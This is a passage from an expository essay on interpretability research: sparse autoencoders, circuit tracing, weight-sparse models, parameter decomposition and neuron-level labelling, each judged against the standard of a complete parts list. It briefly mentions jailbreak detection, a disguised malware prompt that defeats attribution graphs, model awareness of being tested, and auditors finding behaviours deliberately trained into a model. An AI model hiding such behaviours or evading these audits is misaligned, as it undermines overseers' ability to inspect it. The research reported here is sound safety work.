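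They also found that longer lists merge separate features into one. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A list of six entries might have one for each colour and shape, so the SAE would describe a blue square with two entries, "blue" and "square". A list of nine might have one for each combination, so the SAE would need only one entry. The longer list has a lower sparsity penalty, although it contains nothing that the six entries did not. If blue and square each have strength 1 and are at right angles, the two separate features incur a penalty of 2λ, whereas a single "blue square" feature of strength √2 rebuilds the same activations with a penalty of 1.41λ.

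To see how common this was, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions from one of their long lists, treating each direction as an activation to break down. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. They then gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to choose the feature from five candidates. It chose correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. They concluded that no single length gives a list that is unique, complete and atomic, and that researchers should choose a length to suit their task. They studied only two small models and no lists as long as those of 2024, so a better kind of SAE might still produce a single list.

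Extra sequencing reads could correct a letter or fill a gap, but they never showed that A and C were the same letter. Lengthening a feature list does change what counts as a single feature, so a feature counted in one list may have no equivalent in the next. Readthrough genes cause the same problem in the gene catalogue, but the disputed entries there are a small minority.

### The unexplained remainder

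Even with better training, the features may leave out too much of the activations to ignore. Gao and colleagues found that this error fell smoothly as their feature lists grew, but their formula fitted the results much better when it included a constant amount of error that remained at any list length. They suggested that some of the activations might be noise or have a structure other than sparse features.

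Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined this remainder in three open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found it was far from random. A linear function of the original activations could predict between 70 and 95 percent of the variation in the remainder's size, and often about half of the remainder itself. Long feature lists also did badly on mostly the same tokens as short ones.

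Part of the error was not predictable in this way. In the middle layers, that part stayed roughly constant as the lists grew with the number of active features held fixed. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on it, the resulting features were harder to interpret. Putting it back into the models still improved their predictions in proportion to its size. If the trend continues, longer lists of the same kind will never account for it.

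The gaps in chromosome 22 also fell in particular places, but geneticists could estimate the length of most of them and knew they contained ordinary DNA letters. Researchers can measure the variance that an SAE leaves unexplained, but they can't tell how many features it corresponds to, or whether it consists of features at all.

### Tests on practical tasks

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on whether SAEs were useful for a task that matters outside interpretability research. The task was to detect users who were asking a model to do something harmful, including users who disguised the request with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round the model's safeguards. The team compared SAE features with a linear probe (a single weighted sum of the raw activations) trained on labelled examples. They tested both on new kinds of data and on jailbreaks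 that had not appeared in training.

The linear probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar data. No single SAE feature could fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on new data, and training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations also did worse than one trained on the originals, so the SAE had discarded information relevant to the task. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the SAE had missed a concept of harmful intent or the model had no single concept of that kind. They doubted that a canonical set of "true concepts" exists and gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

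Other tests gave similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player, and found no advantage for SAEs over simpler methods. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* criticizes most studies for judging SAEs by proxies such as reconstruction error instead of comparing them with the alternatives on real tasks. The same criticism applies to Ho's plan, because the percentage could rise for years without SAEs becoming more useful.

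### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that these tests used SAEs for the wrong task. In each, the researchers already knew the concept and wanted to detect it or steer the model towards it. A probe has an advantage there because it reads the original activations, and an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than they do. But training a probe requires knowing what to look for. An SAE produces concepts without being given any in advance, so it can suggest answers to open questions, such as which features of a news headline predict how many people click on it, or what a model represents when it does addition.

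This is the strongest defence of feature lists, and it is consistent with the negative results. Smith and colleagues themselves used SAE features to discover that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, which a probe could have exploited. They thought they might have found this without an SAE, and Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results on such problems with simpler methods, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The defence also abandons the comparison with the genome, because a list that reveals one unsuspected concept is useful even if it misses many others. But an investigator who finds no feature for deception can't conclude from an incomplete list that the model has no such concept.

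Researchers still used SAEs in 2026 on these more modest terms. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls them a valuable tool for investigating safety problems. Typically, researchers find a conversation in which a model behaved worryingly and look at which features were active, such as one for distress or one for the model's awareness that someone is testing it. The company's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which introduces a method for turning activations directly into text, says that tools such as SAEs taught its researchers a great deal but "don't speak for themselves".

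The amount of output is a practical difficulty. If 100 features are active on each token, a 500-token reply produces 50,000 feature activations to interpret, many of them about grammar or the choice of a particular word. The June update describes an SAE that works on the average of the activations over a whole reply, which would reduce the total to 100. Researchers tested it on a small open model that had wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while the averaged one's strongest feature was for wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model acting as judge preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a reply 77 percent of the time. But when it had to pick the right reply from ten, it succeeded 74 percent of the time with averaged features and 95 percent with ordinary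 ones.

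## Circuit maps and substitute models

A list of features does not explain how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. Researchers also need to know which parts of the model affect which others, and how strongly. Since 2022 they have developed several methods for finding this out, each with its own scores, but nobody has said what score would indicate a complete account of a whole model.

### Causal scrubbing

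An explanation of a circuit implies that some changes to the network's activations should not affect its behavior. If a researcher believes that one component carries forward only the number of brackets still open, then replacing its activation with one from a different text with the same number of open brackets should leave the model's behavior unchanged. If the explanation leaves a component out, the replacement activation could come from any text.

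In 2022 the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research turned this idea into a test in *Causal Scrubbing*, which treats a hypothesis as a statement of which activations a researcher can resample without affecting the model's behaviour. The researcher makes the permitted swaps using randomly chosen replacement texts and measures how much worse the model performs. Redwood tried this on a small language model that continues repeated text and on a network that checks whether brackets balance.

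The usual score is the percentage of loss recovered, as for sparse autoencoders, but here zero percent is the loss when each text is paired with the model's output for another text.

Causal scrubbing, like other measures of faithfulness, can be satisfied trivially, because a hypothesis that every activation matters permits no swaps and scores 100 percent. Redwood did not supply a measure of how specific a hypothesis is. Even so, causal scrubbing set a demanding standard in a field where few people had worked on measuring how well an interpretation explains a behaviour, as Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues complained in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* still recommends it or a successor, but acknowledges that every existing method scores zero on the strictest available tests.

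### Attribution graphs

Causal scrubbing tests an existing explanation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), published by Anthropic in March 2025, presents a method for generating explanations that starts by building a substitute for the model out of interpretable parts. The substitute uses transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder reads the input to a layer of neurons and predicts the layer's output, rather than reconstructing activations as a sparse autoencoder does, so it can stand in for the neurons. The paper uses a version called the cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one.

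Anthropic researchers trained transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. When they replaced all the research model's neurons with the largest set of features and kept its attention heads, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's about half the time. The test was fairly hard, because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence.

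A substitute that matches the original model's output only half the time is too inaccurate for studying the original, because errors in one layer distort the input to the next. The team therefore made a separate substitute for each prompt, adding an error term wherever the features' output differed from the real neurons' and fixing the attention patterns at the values the original had computed. This version's output always matches the original's exactly, but only because the error terms supply whatever the features miss.

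The team then drew an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. Each edge shows how much one node contributes to another. When attention is fixed, the contributions to a feature add up to its input.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also includes a shortcut that skips Texas. To check the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that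 the model uses an intermediate step here, but in such experiments the team often had to push features to negative multiples of their usual strength, which suggests that the graphs capture only part of each mechanism.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on features and how much on error terms. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines completeness as the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, averaged so that nodes with more influence on the answer count for more. It defines replacement as the share of the paths from prompt to answer that run entirely through features.

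Suppose the answer gets 80 percent of its input from one feature and 20 percent from an error term. The feature gets 75 percent of its input from the prompt and 25 percent from another error term. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Completeness is the weighted average of the answer's 0.8 (weight 1) and the feature's 0.75 (weight 0.8), or 0.78. Each extra step with an error term lowers the replacement score but may hardly change completeness. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, replacement was 0.61 and completeness 0.80. With ordinary transcoders, which give longer chains of features, the figures for the same prompt were 0.37 and 0.78.

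Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the researchers remove the less influential nodes and count them as errors. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, the results were:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The default setting gives the graph with 55 nodes. The team chose this setting by hand to balance keeping the important paths against keeping the graph readable. A stopping rule that required a completeness of 0.95 would therefore also have to specify how large a graph a person can be expected to follow.

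Neither score shows whether the substitute works in the same way as the original. To test that, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the original and compared the effects on other features with the graphs' predictions. The rank correlation over 20 prompts was 0.72. They also disturbed both models in the same way and compared the responses. One layer later, the directions of the two responses had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical, but the differences grew over the following layers. Longer feature lists improved completeness and replacement, but the largest lists did slightly worse on this test. A team that worked only to raise the two scores could therefore end up with a less faithful substitute.

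The method fails completely on some prompts. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to features for text following the letter B. It did not show how the model identified B, 1945, as correct, because that depended on attention patterns, which the method takes as given. When a request for malware was disguised with odd capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the graph could not show why the model refused. Safety researchers would particularly want to understand how models respond to prompts like that.

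Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is informal and describes the prompts they tried, not how much of the model they explained. Researchers have no fixed list of prompts to finish, and each graph's edges hold only for its own prompt, so two graphs cannot be joined as overlapping DNA reads can. Ameisen and colleagues say the goal is a set of interpretable units whose connections hold everywhere, and that their graphs fall short of it.

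### Training a model to be readable

OpenAI tried to avoid tangled connections by training models with very few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many places.

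They tested the models on 20 small tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, that could do the task with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. The algorithm held every other node at its average activation over the training text. The circuits it found were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well.

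The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. Later in the circuit, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. When the researchers removed the nodes in their circuits and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the tasks collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

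A third circuit-based test is more persuasive than either score. The researchers found that the model sets the number of closing square brackets by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full network did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

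The loss target gives each task a definite stopping point, but the researchers chose both the target and the tasks. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, which they picked because they looked simple, and each took about one working day. The explained circuits also cover only a small part of what their components do. In the quotation-mark circuit, the two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the task uses 9. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) addresses this gap by studying what each weight does over the whole training distribution, instead of starting with a task. A conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, describes doing this with an automated pipeline built on a language model.

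Researchers also disagree about whether the pruned circuits are faithful. Holding a node at its average is a weaker test than causal scrubbing, and Gao and colleagues accept that they need some form of scrubbing to be fully confident. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, an independent replication, reproduced their main results but presented evidence that the circuits do not match the model's true computations. This is plausible because the search procedure looks for any small set of nodes that can do the task, and the full model may do it in another way.

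Even a perfectly faithful circuit would explain only the newly trained model, not an existing commercial one. Sequencing a simpler organism bred for the purpose would likewise leave the original organism's genome unknown. OpenAI's sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to reach frontier performance.

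Their main reply is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small translation layers called bridges that convert each model's activations into the other's. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and passed the change across the bridge, which made the dense model much more likely to write a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. This is evidence that the two models share some signals, but it comes from one four-layer dense model and two tasks.

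### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition divides an existing network's weights into simple parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) requires that the parts add up to the network's actual weights, that any one input need as few of them as possible, and that each be as simple as possible. Its method was slow and hard to tune, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) introduced a replacement. The next version, described in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), is the first that the group has applied to an entire language model, though a small one. Several members of the group work at the company Goodfire.

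A layer's weights form one or more matrices, or tables of numbers. The method expresses each matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. For example, a subcomponent that reads (3, 1) and writes (1, 2) has the rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). For the activations (1, 0), the reading is 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3, so the subcomponent writes 3 × (1, 2) = (3, 6). For the activations (1, −3), the reading is zero, so the researcher could delete the subcomponent on that input without any effect.

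Parameter decomposition splits a matrix into subcomponents and puts whatever they leave out into a remainder, so the total always equals the original matrix. This gives the method a known total to account for, which feature lists lack. But the total is exact even if the remainder contains everything, so an exact total is evidence of progress only if the remainder is small and the subcomponents are meaningful.

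A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, from 0 to 1. At 0, it should be possible to shrink the subcomponent by any amount without changing the model's output. At 1, it has to stay at full strength. Training then minimises five quantities together:

- the change in the model's output when the method shrinks unimportant subcomponents by random amounts;
- the same change when an adversarial search picks the amounts that do the most damage;
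- the total importance, so that each token needs few subcomponents;
- a penalty on subcomponents that are important often, to split up those that do several unrelated jobs;
- the size of the remainder.

The adversarial search prevents the mistake of dismissing subcomponents whose effects cancel each other. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to a word's score and another subtracts 3. Deleting both changes nothing, so a weaker test would wrongly classify both as unimportant. The adversary deletes only one of them, which changes the output.

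The model that the team decomposed has four layers and 67 million weights, about 28 million of them outside the tables that convert tokens to activations and back, which the team left alone. Of 38,912 available subcomponents, 9,972 remained in use, and an average of 205 were active at each token. The team checked how well the model predicted text after various deletions, leaving out the remainder each time. The last column gives the share of the original training computation after which the model had first predicted text equally well:

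| Version of the model | Loss | Training computation recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

On this measure, the losses look much larger than in the middle column. An increase of 0.01 is equivalent to losing 18 percent of the training computation. The last two rows are the ones to compare with OpenAI's feature list for GPT-4, which recovered about 10 percent while replacing only one layer. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed nearly the whole network, but the network was tiny, and they caution that comparisons between different models may not be fair.

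The adversarial results are less encouraging. After 20 steps of searching for damaging deletions, the model's output probabilities had diverged from the original's by 0.83 on the team's measure. The divergence reached 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320. Certain combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can therefore matter a great deal, which violates the condition the team set. Bushnaq and colleagues say complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. That may be right, but it leaves open how many steps a finished decomposition should survive.

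The method has two advantages over attribution graphs. It divides up attention layers, including computations that several heads share, and its parts belong to the model itself, so a researcher can edit them. For example, the team rewrote by hand the part of the network involved in predicting words for emotions. The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but a commercial model with a trillion weights would be about 15,000 times larger than the one the team decomposed. A comment in the discussion of the paper concedes that the method would have trouble separating circuits in the same layer if the model used them all on every token.

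### Interference weights

If the connections between features held for every prompt, researchers could read them once instead of building a new graph for each prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found these connections hard to read because many of the strongest link features that never activate together. The likely cause is superposition, which lets a feature affect anything that takes input from an overlapping feature, even though training gave the network no reason to form that connection.

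In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of Anthropic looked for such connections in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. They replaced its neurons with a transcoder of 4,096 features and calculated the direct effect of every token, position and feature on the others and on the output. There are 331 million of these effects, called virtual weights, which is over 100 times the number of weights in the original. There are so many because every pair of units gets its own number, whereas in the real network all the units share a residual stream of 256 dimensions.

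The token "IN" directly raises the scores of some next tokens through virtual weights, and the largest of these weights goes to "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so whenever this weight affects a prediction there, it makes the prediction worse.

Turner and colleagues gave weights two scores. The first, effectiveness, estimates how much the model's output probabilities would change if the weight were zero. For a weight w that acts directly on the score of one possible next token, it is

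½ w² × (average of s² p(1 − p))

where s is the strength of the source and p is the probability the model gives to that token. Suppose s is always 1. A weight of 4 towards a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.000008. A weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of one half has an effectiveness of 0.125, about 16,000 times as much. Large weights can therefore be nearly irrelevant if other parts of the network always outvote them.

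The second score, helpfulness, is the average rise in the loss when the researcher removes the weight, so a negative score means the weight does harm. Measuring helpfulness takes a lot of data because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. The team measured it for a sample of 7,765 weights over a billion tokens. The two scores resemble the rival definitions of function in the argument over ENCODE. Effectiveness, like a biochemical assay, measures whether a weight does anything, and helpfulness measures whether its effect serves the purpose that training selected for.

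Helpful and harmful virtual weights turned up at every size, so a weight's size is a poor guide to whether it matters. Effectiveness was a better guide. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while moderately effective ones were a mixture. Removing the least effective 70 percent of all virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, from a starting value of 3.38, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07.

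The remaining 15 percent of the 331 million virtual weights is about 50 million, 17 times as many weights as the original network has. When the team cut the virtual weights to 1 percent, roughly the size of the original, predictions became much worse. Nearly half the sampled weights helped on average. The team estimated that keeping 90 percent of the total helpfulness would take 2.4 percent of the weights, or about 8 million, and keeping 99 percent would take 13.6 percent, or about 45 million. These estimates leave out the effects of removing many weights together.

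Each of the 8 million virtual weights might still be easier to understand than one of the original 2.9 million, so the longer description could be worth having. But even for a one-layer model, removing interference has not yet produced a list of connections short enough for a person to read. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better score would help much. They suspect that the units are wrong, and that grouping tokens by language or part of speech, for example, might make most of the weights unnecessary. They suggest that researchers could recognise better units by how many of the connections between them could be discarded.

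That would be a useful way to compare two descriptions, but discarding interference changes the network being described. Anyone trying to predict the real network's mistakes needs to include the harmful weights. Both scores also depend on the text used to measure them, so a description without the discarded weights would hold only for inputs like those in the sample.

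## Labelling every neuron

If Turner and colleagues are right that the units are the problem, neurons are the obvious ones to reconsider. The number of features depends on how long a list researchers ask for, but a network has a fixed number of neurons. Researchers stopped using neurons as their basic unit because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had worked with Olah at OpenAI on the first studies of circuits, argued that abandoning them had been a mistake. If he is right, labelling a network's parts has a definite end.

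### The cat, the car and the dogs

Much of the early evidence against labelling networks neuron by neuron came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Its most famous puzzling neuron responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning that it seems to have several unrelated functions, and they took superposition to be the cause. Cammarata now thinks they misread this neuron. It responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

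The other well-known example was a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019. A feature for cars in one layer seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next. They concluded that the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons for later layers to read, but Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the combination. He never saw another circuit with this structure and knows of no other published example.

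Losing two examples does not refute superposition, but Cammarata also tested it more directly. He retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the original, but 99 to 100 percent were in the retrained network. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks that run short of neurons combine unrelated concepts in the same neurons, the small versions should have done this the most. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts. For example, a small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a large one has separate neurons for particular kinds of car.

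This is good evidence that the tangles in InceptionV1 came mainly from its design. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent many more things than an image classifier does.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation. As training continues, a neuron starts to detect things closely related to what it already detects. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training would think it detected two unrelated things. The explanation needs some limit, because a long enough chain of related concepts could connect almost any two. Watching neurons during training, as Cammarata did, shows whether the intermediate steps occurred.

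### Nine poles in ten

Cammarata's figures for language models count poles, and each neuron has two. Neurons in many current language models compute two weighted sums of their input. The first passes through a function that maps most negative values to nearly zero, and the neuron multiplies the result by the second sum. If the first sum is 4 and the second is −2, the activation is about −8. When the activation is negative, the neuron subtracts its fixed vector from the residual stream instead of adding it. Positive and negative activations can therefore serve different purposes, and each counts as a pole.

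In preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that about 90 percent of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights.

Earlier estimates were far lower. Cammarata recalls that in 2023 an Anthropic study of a one-layer model gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability. That same year, his own project at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the increase to better tools and newer models, but in a note to the estimate he says that the figure also depends on how many weak activations one counts, how deep in the network the neurons are, and what one regards as a single thing.

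He gives the example of a neuron for the Titanic. Its strongest activations are on text about the ship, and its weaker ones are on other voyages and on steam engines. An automated tool also attributed unrelated functions to it. On inspection, the neuron was often predicting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it analysed only the preceding text. In the sets he examined more closely, about 97 percent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when counting strong activations, though the samples were small.

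Cammarata includes a percentage only because early reviewers wanted one, and he warns against optimising it or relying on its precision. The warning is sensible, but it means the 90 percent can't serve as a standard for completion, as the Bermuda error limit did. The sequencing centres knew what error rate they had to reach before they measured their own.

### Goodfire's study of one model

On 10 November 2026 Goodfire published a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), along with an online atlas of neurons. The team, which included Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its neurons are grouped into blocks called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token.

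They named three ways neurons could have failed as units. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role. A neuron might respond strongly to text too varied for a short description to cover. Or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when and how strongly a neuron activates.

When the team ablated the weakest 92.2 percent of expert neuron activations each time the model ran, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. Most of a neuron's influence comes from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so a description of only those may cover most of what the neuron does.

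The weakest activations belong to different neurons on different tokens, so the 92.2 percent does not mean that the model could permanently lose most of its neurons. The 2.9 percent rise in loss may also understate how much ability the model lost. Bushnaq (2024) made this complaint about sparse autoencoders in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*. In the four-layer model that Bushnaq's group later decomposed, a 2.9 percent rise would take the loss from 2.71 to about 2.79. That is between the losses of the version that recovered 82 percent of the training computation and the one that recovered 27 percent. The conversion would be different for a larger model, but without one, a percentage rise in loss does not show how much ability the ablation removed.

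The largest gap in the sparsity result is that it comes from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token. The share fell as models grew, from 37.9 percent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the number of neurons kept rose in all four families of ordinary models, those without experts:

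| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a clear label, fully explaining one predicted token could involve 286,000 neurons.

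The same post points out that Goodfire's figure leaves out the shared expert, a block of neurons that the model uses on every token. Goodfire kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8 percent, and left the shared expert untouched. Counting the shared expert's neurons raises the share kept to about 18 percent. Ranking all the neurons together lowers it to 12 percent for the same loss, so Goodfire's qualitative conclusion still holds, though the number is less striking. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the router sorted tokens. Nobody has yet checked whether this is also true of the model Goodfire used.

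### What the descriptions predict

Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron's activations and which later neurons used its output, and grouped activations with similar connections into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one whose effects far outweighed those of the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

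This way of counting is more useful than asking whether the texts look alike, because texts on different subjects may require the same computation. It also changes what "one job" means, so a neuron that would have failed in an earlier study for responding to two subjects can pass here if the rest of the network uses it the same way for both.

Research agents wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and the team tested the descriptions in several ways. In one test, a language model acting as judge read the description and predicted whether the neuron would activate in a given passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternatives were random text. Random text is an easy comparison, since a passage that activates a neuron for Colorado, for example, seldom resembles one chosen at random. If a neuron activates strongly on one in 10,000 ordinary passages, and the judge is right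 95 percent of the time whether or not the neuron activates, the judge would probably find that passage but would also wrongly flag about 500 others.

In a harder test, the judge had to simulate the neuron's activation token by token. The team ablated the neuron, substituted the simulated activations, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The simulation repaired 73 percent of a ceiling on the damage that could be repaired, and only in the high-activation range. If ablation did 10 units of damage and the ceiling were 6, the simulation would repair about 4.4 units. The result also applies to ablating a single neuron. Replacing every neuron with a simulation at once would be much closer to a test of the whole atlas, and errors would then build up from layer to layer.

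The agents could also use a description to write text that activated a neuron more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is the most impressive of the three results, because the descriptions worked on text outside the sample. It shows that a description identifies something that strongly activates the neuron, but not that it identifies everything that does.

It is not yet known how far the results extend to unusual inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and suggests harder kinds, including patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, random strings of words, odd tokens known to cause strange behaviour, developers' system prompts, and jailbreaks. The author proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Goodfire's descriptions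 would have to meet this standard on the kinds of text that matter most for safety, where a model may do something its developers have not seen.

### A label for each of 458,752 neurons

In 2024, the AI research laboratory Transluce used language models to write descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. These scored slightly higher than human-written descriptions on Transluce's automated measure of quality, 0.61 against 0.55. Yet nobody declared the model explained, and some of the descriptions turned out to miss what was important about their neurons.

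*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of a neuron near the end of the same Llama model that promotes the word "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated description covers what activates it and doesn't mention John. Judged by its contribution to the output, the neuron has a single function, even though the texts that activate it mix computer security with the Bible.

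Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, examined what neurons add to the residual stream. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. If that holds in general, researchers could use one vocabulary for nearly all of a model's layers.

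Facts were harder to locate. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. That is encouraging for anyone trying to interpret the network, but searching the neuron labels would not find a single neuron that stores the fact.

Neurons also seem to be usable units for circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also from Transluce, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, and used them to trace circuits. A circuit made of the model's own neurons does not need the transcoders that Anthropic's attribution graphs depend on, so it avoids the errors that come from replacing those neurons.

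In their second post, Shone and Dunlap also used neurons, chosen by their descriptions and outputs, to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat searches by keyword or similarity, but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately trained into a model. As with feature lists, neuron descriptions are probably most useful to someone with no labelled examples to train a classifier on.

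### Ninety percent and a hundredth of a percent

Cammarata's essay also drew sharp criticism, some of which *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that left the underlying problems as hard as before. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but thought it did not change the overall picture of the field much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of what goes on inside the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

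The "hunch" criticism was fairer in October than it is now, because researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic have published measurements that support parts of the essay. Nanda's view is consistent with *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which he wrote with his team the year before. The team had already turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly, and a more readable parts list does not by itself solve those problems.

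Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent are percentages of different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Cammarata's figure is the share of poles that have one main function. Hilton's refers to the model's inner workings as a whole, including how the parts affect one another.

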